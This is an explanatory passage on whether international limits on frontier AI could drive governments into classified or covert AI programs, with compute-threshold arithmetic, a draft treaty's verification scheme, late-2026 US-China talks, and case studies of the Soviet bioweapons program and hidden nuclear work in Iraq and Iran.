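# How international AI restrictions could push frontier development into classified programs

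## The claim that restrictions would drive AI work into secrecy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to limit or halt that work because they fear that people could use such systems to make weapons, or that humans could lose control of them. Critics sometimes object that governments would continue the work despite a ban, in military laboratories and under classified contracts, where outside scientists, legislators and rival states could no longer watch it.

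The objection is that if an international regime restricts frontier AI, at least one government will still want the capability. Working on it openly would bring sanctions, cut off supplies or provoke a rival, so that government would continue the work in secret. Any one of these three claims could be false while the others hold.

One claim is that the restriction itself causes the government to hide its AI work. Finding a secret project in a treaty state does not prove this, since governments also hide weapons research from rivals when no treaty exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. They thought governments might build them after recognizing the geopolitical stakes of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter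 than humans at all cognitive tasks). If they are right, rivalry alone could produce secret projects, and a treaty might add little to the motive.

Another claim is that a government could move AI development into secrecy. To do so, it would need chips, electricity, money, skilled people and legal authority over all of them. It might classify research, give AI companies classified contracts, launch a national megaproject (a very large, centrally directed development effort) or nationalize the companies.

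The last claim is that other states would not find out in time. The exposure lag is the time between the start of prohibited work and its public or official exposure. Secrecy succeeds only if the project reaches its goal before others have had time to respond to its exposure. A two-year lag would protect a project that takes 18 months but might not protect one that takes ten years.

### Training, chips and data centers

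Developers create an AI model through training, in which computers process large datasets and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Pre-training produces a general model, and post-training refines it. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. Models trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that this is an observed pattern that no scientific law guarantees.

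AI computation runs on specialized chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Frontier developers connect thousands of them in data centers, which also hold networking, power and cooling equipment. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors could restrict a site to inference by permitting only slow connections.

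Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used in that process. China's emerging domestic industry is the main exception. Most proposals regulate computation because this concentration makes chips easier for officials to count than ideas.

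A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which an agreement's rules apply. Scher and colleagues assume that chips use faster 8-bit arithmetic and reach half of their peak speed. Under these assumptions, sixteen H100s perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The table applies the same assumptions to a 100-day training run.

| Training compute | Rule that begins there | H100s needed for 100 days |
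|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring, in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence | 1 to 2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition, in the same draft | about 120 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | "Systemic risk" category in the EU AI Act | about 1,200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order | about 12,000 |

### What an agreement might restrict

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the scale of some near-frontier models of 2025. It would also prohibit post-training existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing.

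The draft would also require each state to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, which the state would report to the treaty body and open to checks. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of the chips in these clusters, listing their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the treaty body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

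Scher and colleagues base much of this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras and some 23,000 seals. A state without nuclear weapons may hold nuclear material if it accepts these checks, and the draft would let a state keep its AI chips on similar terms. A technical body would run the chip checks under a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

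Other proposals are looser or put the limit elsewhere. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected from treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. They recommend a threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers and could pause their work. Some of the proposals they reviewed would reserve the largest models for a joint international laboratory. That might weaken a government's motive for a secret project by giving it a lawful share in the capability, but it might not satisfy a government that wants the capability for itself alone.

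Whether a secret program would be exposed depends partly on the size of its cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect that those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. A state could therefore break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit with a cluster that others might well miss. A 10²⁶ FLOP run completed in 100 days would need a site of roughly the size that intelligence services could probably find, but a government could spread the run over a year and use about 3,200 chips.

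Better algorithms would shrink the site further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, work that had required 12,000 chips would require roughly 150. This is why they propose restricting research as well as hardware. Any regime that restricts only chips is vulnerable to such progress, because a secret team could make the same discoveries without publishing them.

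### A state's options

A government facing such an agreement can comply, refuse to join, withdraw later, seek an exemption or cheat. If it complies, it gives up the prohibited capability. In return, it keeps its existing chips under supervision, can buy new ones, and gets some assurance that its rivals have stopped too.

India, Pakistan and Israel set a precedent for refusal by never signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. The AI agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would make refusal harder than it was for those countries. Member states would normally deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders. If an outsider worked toward superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

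North Korea joined the nuclear treaty, left it and built weapons. The equivalent danger for AI is that a state joins an agreement, builds up a chip industry with other members' help, and then leaves. Arms control specialists use the term breakout for a party's dash to a prohibited capability before the others can respond. To slow a breakout, the draft's council could cap annual chip production, and both of its founding members would have to agree before anyone sold chipmaking equipment abroad.

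An exemption lets a state do otherwise restricted work without breaking the rules. The draft's technical body could authorize training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology. It could also accept lighter physical inspection and more automated checks at military and intelligence data centers. Scher and colleagues still want proof that nobody at those sites is doing dangerous AI work. They concede that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if members saw it as unfair.

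That leaves cheating, which they list among the main threats to their own plan: a member state that backs a secret project.

A state has more to gain from secretly violating AI restrictions than from openly refusing them when open refusal would have serious consequences, hidden work is nearly as productive as open work, and exposure would probably come late. A small country that refuses openly could lose its chip supply and might face attack. Other states have much less power to punish the United States or China. For either of them, the main drawback of open refusal is that the other would resume its own program. If one cheated, it would hope to advance alone while its rival still followed the restrictions.

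Secrecy also hinders a project, which must do without some chips and cannot recruit openly. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so foreign agencies could notice when well-known researchers stop publishing or change jobs.

Treaty designers face a trade-off because harsh treatment of outsiders gives states a reason to join, but also makes joining and then cheating more attractive relative to staying out. Better verification reduces cheating directly, so the third claim, about exposure, matters a great deal to the first.

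### Classified and covert work

A classified program is work whose content is withheld by law, whether or not its existence is public. The United States is known to design nuclear warheads, for example, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about their manufacture secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless officials release it. A covert program is work whose existence or true purpose is hidden from the other parties to an agreement. The Soviet Union ran one when it kept developing biological weapons after joining the 1972 treaty that banned them.

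Most covert programs are also classified at home, but a classified program need not break any agreement. Inspectors could know about a military data center and check it under confidentiality rules while the public learned nothing. A treaty might also create classified work directly. Scher and colleagues propose limits on AI research under which states would stop anyone from publishing or teaching prohibited methods, and they cite the 1946 act as a precedent. It is therefore easier to show that restrictions would lead to classified work than to covert work, because complying with a treaty can itself produce classified work, while covert work requires a government to deceive its treaty partners.

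Classified and covert work also cause different harms. Classification hides AI work from outside scientists, the press, and perhaps most legislators, while covert work defeats the agreement itself. The two can overlap, because a site with lawful military secrets and restricted access for foreign inspectors would be a convenient place to hide a prohibited training run.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

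No binding international limit on frontier AI appears to exist. The White House accord that American AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries agreed the same month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that the White House said it would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

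The United States and China also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought incident notification was achievable but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. One of them, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. As of November 17, the talks were still due, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

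Trump and Xi Jinping met again that week in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Even on Bessent's account, the agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and would leave both countries free to train whatever they like.

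Trump's position is unclear. On the same trip, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

American export controls are the closest example of a restriction in force. The Commerce Department tightened them on November 16, and the new rules also cover overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own supply. This shows a state working around a restriction, and outsiders would find it harder to count chips from a purely domestic industry. It is weak evidence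 about treaties, though, because China never accepted these controls. China breaks no promise by developing AI without American chips, so it has less reason to hide the work than a treaty member would.

There is no direct evidence of a treaty's effect, so any test of the claim has to rely on indirect evidence. Weapons programs that continued under earlier treaties can show why governments hid them and how long it took for them to be exposed. Current contracts and secrecy laws can show which routes are open for AI. Models such as Plan A, a scenario in which a secret project continues during a US-China pause, offer estimates that depend on their assumptions. The historical record includes only covert programs that were eventually exposed, so it probably understates how long exposure takes, whichever cases are chosen.

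## The Soviet biological weapons program after the 1972 ban

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons program while it was a party to the treaty that banned such weapons. It hid much of the work in civilian institutes, and other governments learned the program's full size only after insiders defected.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a stricter British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The convention permits defensive work such as vaccine development, so a laboratory can lawfully keep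 and study deadly microbes.

Other governments therefore had to rely on national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, and on whatever insiders told them. The Soviet case can show how long a large program may last when foreign inspectors have no right to enter, but it cannot show how a violator would fare against the chip registers and declared facilities that Scher and colleagues propose for AI. The hidden nuclear and chemical programs of inspected states are a better guide to that.

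Leitenberg writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the offensive program at the end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. By either account, Soviet leaders decided to expand the program before they signed the ban.

### Biopreparat and its civilian cover

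In 1971, the Soviet government issued a top-secret edict that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of an organization called Biopreparat. Officials founded it in April 1974 under the civilian agency for the microbiological industry. Biopreparat was publicly a civilian body but secretly reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the weapons program.

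Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its height, according to Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021), and some estimates reach 40,000. It was only one part of the program. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five microbiological facilities under the Ministry of Defense and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Biopreparat ran some of the civilian sites, and others belonged to the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The military also had a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

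Soviet planners called a cover story a "legend", and Biopreparat's was convincing because much of it was true. The country already had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, and Biopreparat itself supplied vaccines and antibiotics. In 1974, the government issued a second edict to promote biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave the military project a real civilian program as cover.

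The Soviet Union also kept factories that could switch from civilian products to weapons in wartime. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight and estimates that together they could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. A visitor might find nothing suspicious at such a plant for much of its life. The Soviet Union held finished stocks as well. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official, wrote of hundreds of tons of anthrax.

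Few people inside the program knew much about it. Staff needed a special "Series F" clearance, which the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* places above Top Secret. According to Zilinskas, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how leaders made decisions about the weapons. Leitenberg also found that military officers habitually lied about the program to Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, and to the rest of the Politburo, the country's highest political body.

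A government could hide AI work in a similar way. The same chips can serve ordinary customers and train a prohibited model, so a secret project inside a genuine cloud computing company would have a cover at least as good as Biopreparat's. It might also need far fewer people, so fewer could reveal it. But a weapons plant that makes vaccines in peacetime can wait for years without doing prohibited work, whereas a prohibited training run occupies thousands of chips for months.

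### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news reached the West. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief report of a germ accident that October and added details early in 1980. The United States already had satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979, but its analysts examined them closely only after émigrés had told them where to look. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and a visit by the Soviet defense minister.

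The Soviet government blamed tainted meat for the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region, and veterinarians had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people, so the story was plausible. The CIA thought the military site had released spores into the air and that some later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. It asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He was skeptical because the intelligence reports contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, which people get from eating infected meat, and because he doubted the second-hand accounts behind them. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

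Foreigners could not enter Sverdlovsk, so nobody could settle the cause of the outbreak. Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, and Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992 and returning in 1993. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and the team's map placed nearly all of them in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. He published these findings in *Science* in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak. Former workers in the Soviet program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter at the anthrax production plant.

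Even then, experts disagreed about what the accident proved. Meselson estimated that the site had released between a few milligrams and a gram, which might have come from lawful defensive research. American weapons specialists thought it must have released pounds. An AI treaty that allows some training runs and prohibits others could lead to similar disputes, where experts agree that a data center exists but disagree about what it was used for.

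After the accident, the Soviet government moved anthrax production to a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

### The defectors and the Russian admission

American intelligence had suspicions beyond Sverdlovsk. While the program was still running, the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that several Ministry of Defense installations could produce disease agents on a large scale. It also thought the military was funding and using relevant work at research institutes, but it greatly underestimated the program.

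Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, was the first insider to reveal the program's size. He defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described a huge organization developing genetically engineered pathogens. Britain shared the information with the United States, but neither government published it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet papers to reconstruct what followed in Moscow. In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information about Sverdlovsk with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea the next day.

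The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest to the Soviet government on May 14, 1990. By Leitenberg's count, Western leaders and officials pressed it as many as 15 times over the next 14 months to close the program. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed. Western experts first visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director since 1988, moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek there. He confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it. In February of that year, Russian President Boris Yeltsin privately told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct, and he said so publicly in May.

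The exposure lag depends on which of these events counts as exposure and on when the work became prohibited. The convention did not fully bind the Soviet Union until March 1975, but a government that signs a treaty already commits not to defeat its purpose, so the table gives the lag from both the signing and March 1975.

| Event | Years after signature (April 1972) | Years after entry into force (March 1975) |
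|---|---|---|
| First press report of a germ accident, October 1979 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Pasechnik's defection, October 1989 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| British and American protest, May 1990 | 18.1 | 15.1 |
| Yeltsin's public admission, May 1992 | 20.1 | 17.2 |

The best single figure for the lag is about 15 years, from the ban's entry into force to the protest. The 1979 press report exposed an accident at one military site, but outsiders still knew little about Biopreparat ten years later. The lag might have been longer without Pasechnik, but a defector could just as easily have come forward in 1980, so 15 years is not a reliable estimate of how long a secret program stays hidden.

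Any of these lags would be long enough for a prohibited AI project. A covert team that spread each 10²⁶ FLOP training run over a year could complete four even in the 4.6 years before the first press report. An AI project is also unlikely to reveal itself by killing people downwind. But a large data center uses a great deal of electricity, which could help satellites and analysts find it before anyone defects.

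Exposure did not reliably stop the work. The United States and Britain judged that the program was still running in September 1992, when they persuaded Russia to promise access to its military biological facilities. Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has officially maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

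### Whether the ban caused the secrecy

The Soviet program was secret more than four decades before the convention. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that the Soviet Union ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928, which prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their possession. That same year, the Revolutionary Military Council issued a secret decree to start an offensive program. When Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced in 1938 that the country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an enemy that used them first, his superiors regarded the speech as a serious indiscretion. The program's civilian disguise also predated the ban. In the late 1950s, the government began building factories that could switch to biological weapons, and it later transferred two of them to Biopreparat.

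According to a Biopreparat scientist whom Zilinskas cites, the Soviet program was producing so little by the late 1960s that the military considered ending it. The program then grew enormously while diplomats were negotiating and signing the ban. If the ban was irrelevant, the expansion must have had another cause.

Zilinskas finds several motives behind the Soviet program. Western scientists were developing genetic engineering, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971, he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country needed the new methods for biological weapons. He is said to have remarked that the committee would not fund ten medicines but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas warns that this may be apocryphal.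 General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, wanted to save it from critics in the military. The General Staff feared American technical superiority and a possible war with China.

None of these motives depended on a treaty, but they would have mattered less if the treaty had made cheating dangerous. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the program secret among the six factors behind the decision. Signing also had diplomatic value, since Brezhnev wanted better relations with the United States and access to Western credit and technology. Because the treaty had no inspections, he could seek these benefits while pursuing the weapons program.

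The evidence for this account is incomplete. Soviet records of the program's creation remain classified, and none of the officers who ran the program has described it honestly. Historians have had to rely mostly on Biopreparat scientists, who were not present when leaders made the decisions. Even Pasechnik knew of Ovchinnikov's memorandum only from friends.

The ban probably deepened the secrecy. Zilinskas argues that officials classified biological weapons more strictly than nuclear ones because the biological program was about to become illegal. After signing, the government could no longer openly threaten enemies with these weapons, so it gave up using them as a deterrent and relied on surprise. This suggests that an AI ban might turn an acknowledged military program into a covert one, even if rivalry would have produced the program anyway.

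### Soviet suspicion and the American example

Soviet officials also had reasons to think the United States was cheating, and American agencies had supplied some of those reasons. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that a covert American program continued. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

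Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Historians disagree about how much harm its deception did. In their 2012 history of the program, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax work massively, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, after describing his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both judgments could be right, since the false reports might have affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union prepared but not its decision to violate the convention.

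Many people in the program believed they were matching an American effort. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials suspected that the American work had moved to universities and private companies, much as they were moving their own into civilian institutes. Yet Soviet intelligence never found an American offensive program, and senior intelligence officers probably had enough raw information to know that it had ended.

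The United States had stopped its biological weapons program without a treaty. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a Red Cross overview, notes that Washington decided to destroy its stockpile whether or not an international agreement followed. Workers destroyed the weapons by 1972 while journalists watched, and the government converted the facilities to other uses. American officials had concluded that biological weapons had little military value.

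Each superpower had therefore chosen its course before it signed the convention, and without inspections the convention did little to change either choice. The American example gives limited reason to expect restraint over frontier AI, because Nixon gave up a weapon that his government did not think it needed. The example also shows that even a genuine renunciation may not reassure a rival. If the United States or China stopped training its most capable models, the other could suspect that the work had moved into a classified laboratory or a private company, and would have reason to continue its own work in secret.

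## Hidden nuclear work in Iraq, Iran and North Korea

Iraq, Iran and North Korea each did secret nuclear work while they belonged to a treaty that, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, provided for inspections. Inspectors at first missed most of this work. They later became much better at finding traces of it, but exposure often failed to stop it.

### The treaty bargain and early safeguards

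The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five promised to negotiate toward disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they could use nuclear energy and trade in civilian nuclear technology. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

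This bargain allows a state to legally come close to building a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons, and the same centrifuges can do both. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and that plutonium can also be used for either power or weapons. The NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment, as Iran pointed out in 2025 when it defended its production of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

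Under the standard safeguards agreement of the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors measure it to check whether a "significant quantity" is missing. The IAEA sets this quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agreement formally covers all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, but in practice inspectors went to agreed points in declared facilities and checked that the declared material was still there.

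Countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, had wanted inspectors to have limited access because they feared disruption and commercial espionage. Many officials also assumed that a cheating state would take material from a declared plant, since building a whole secret production line seemed too difficult. The IAEA could request a special inspection outside declared plants, but it had little information of its own to justify one.

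The IAEA also learned about new plants late. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that the original rule normally required a state to submit design information no later than 180 days before a facility first received nuclear material. A government could therefore lawfully build an enrichment plant for years without telling the agency.

### Iraq's secret enrichment program

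Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. In the 1970s, it bought a French research reactor, Osirak, for its nuclear center at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. Israel said Iraq had meant to use it to make bombs.

Over the next decade, Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium, mainly with calutrons, which send a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, so uranium-235 lands in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project but abandoned them as inefficient, and Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive them. Iraq also worked on centrifuges, with help from German engineers. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, and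 by 1987 Iraq had begun work on turning the material it planned to produce into a weapon.

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha about twice a year during this period and checked the declared reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists secretly researched enrichment in other buildings of the same complex. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel for a single bomb. Coalition bombing interrupted that effort in January 1991.

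Foreign intelligence agencies had missed most of the program too. The US Air Force's survey of the air war found that planners had started with two nuclear targets, while inspectors eventually found more than twenty sites.

The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare its nuclear work and let inspectors go wherever they chose. Iraq at first denied having an enrichment program. An Iraqi defector described the calutrons, and satellites helped inspectors track the equipment as Iraqi crews moved it. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the program in July, ten years after the Osirak strike.

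Exposure was only part of the reason Iraq's program ended. Iraq had also just lost a war, and the inspectors had powers that the NPT had never given them. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had not restarted the program after 1991.

### The debate over the Osirak strike

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed. In her account, Iraqi scientists had been drifting toward the ability to make a bomb before the strike, without a firm political decision to build one. The strike also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Despite this and gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later.

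The timing fits her argument. In September 1981, three months after the strike, Iraqi officials released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and he then led the enrichment work. Osirak may have been less dangerous than Israel believed, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had misused it. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, concluded that the secret program brought Iraq much closer to a bomb than its earlier work could have. His comments appear in *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion article in The American Conservative.

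Defenders of the strike reply that it bought time, since Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the coalition in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the slower route partly supports them. They also doubt that Iraq's earlier intentions were peaceful, because it was rich in oil yet had bought a large reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium, along with Italian laboratory equipment that could separate plutonium. Iraq had also been at war with Iran for nine months when Israel attacked, and the war could have led Saddam to order a weapons program even without the strike.

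There is better evidence that the Osirak strike made Iraq's nuclear program larger than that it created Iraq's interest in a bomb. The delay it caused may also have mattered only because Saddam invaded Kuwait. The Modern War Institute notes that without the invasion, the program might have produced a weapon. It describes Osirak as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

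The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly concludes from the wider record that strikes may halt a program for a time, but can also push it underground and give the attacker false confidence. Iraq is therefore good evidence that an attack can drive nuclear work into secrecy, but not that treaty limits do, because Iraq had been an NPT member for more than a decade before the strike.

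### What the Additional Protocol changed

After Iraq's hidden nuclear work came to light, governments accepted that inspectors had to look for undeclared work as well as count declared material. From 1992, the IAEA asked states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it, under a rule called modified Code 3.1. In 1997, its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards.

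A state with an Additional Protocol must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice for another building at a nuclear site they are already visiting. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to declare the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have asked to enter them.

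The protocol also lets inspectors collect environmental samples on these visits. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. A mass spectrometer sorts the atoms by mass to measure the share of uranium-235. If the share is well above the natural 0.7 percent, someone has enriched the uranium. Particles can survive for years in dust, drains and cracks, so a government may struggle to remove them all.

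The protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, 142 states had one in force, according to *Iran response to IAEA Board report* (2025), a blog post that criticizes Iran's refusal to apply its own. Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency, had none. A state can also limit what inspectors see at a sensitive site. The protocol mainly covers nuclear material and the industry that produces it, so inspectors may find little when scientists test detonators or model a warhead on a computer.

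### Iran's enrichment plants

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. It began centrifuge research in 1985, during its war with Iraq, and two years later bought designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to be a large enrichment plant. American intelligence agencies had probably been watching it already.

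Under the 180-day rule, Iran could argue that it had been free to build at Natanz without telling the IAEA. Its clearer violations were failing to report uranium that it imported from China in 1991 and uranium gas that it fed into test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran renovated the workshop before inspectors took samples there in 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. Some of the particles that inspectors found in Iran had arrived on used Pakistani equipment. Sampling could prove that enriched uranium had been present, but establishing who had enriched it took years of further investigation.

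Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol from that December until February 2006. It then resumed enrichment at Natanz, which was by then under inspection.

By that time Iran was probably already planning a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow near Qom. It told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, apparently after learning that American, French and British intelligence services knew about it. The three countries' leaders announced it publicly days later. Construction had begun two or three years earlier. Iran said it needed a protected site because of threats to attack its other facilities. It also said the original 180-day rule applied because it had gone back to that rule in 2007, but the IAEA replied that Iran could not change the rule on its own. Exposure brought inspectors into Fordow but did not close it, and enrichment began there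 about two years later.

### Iran's weapons research

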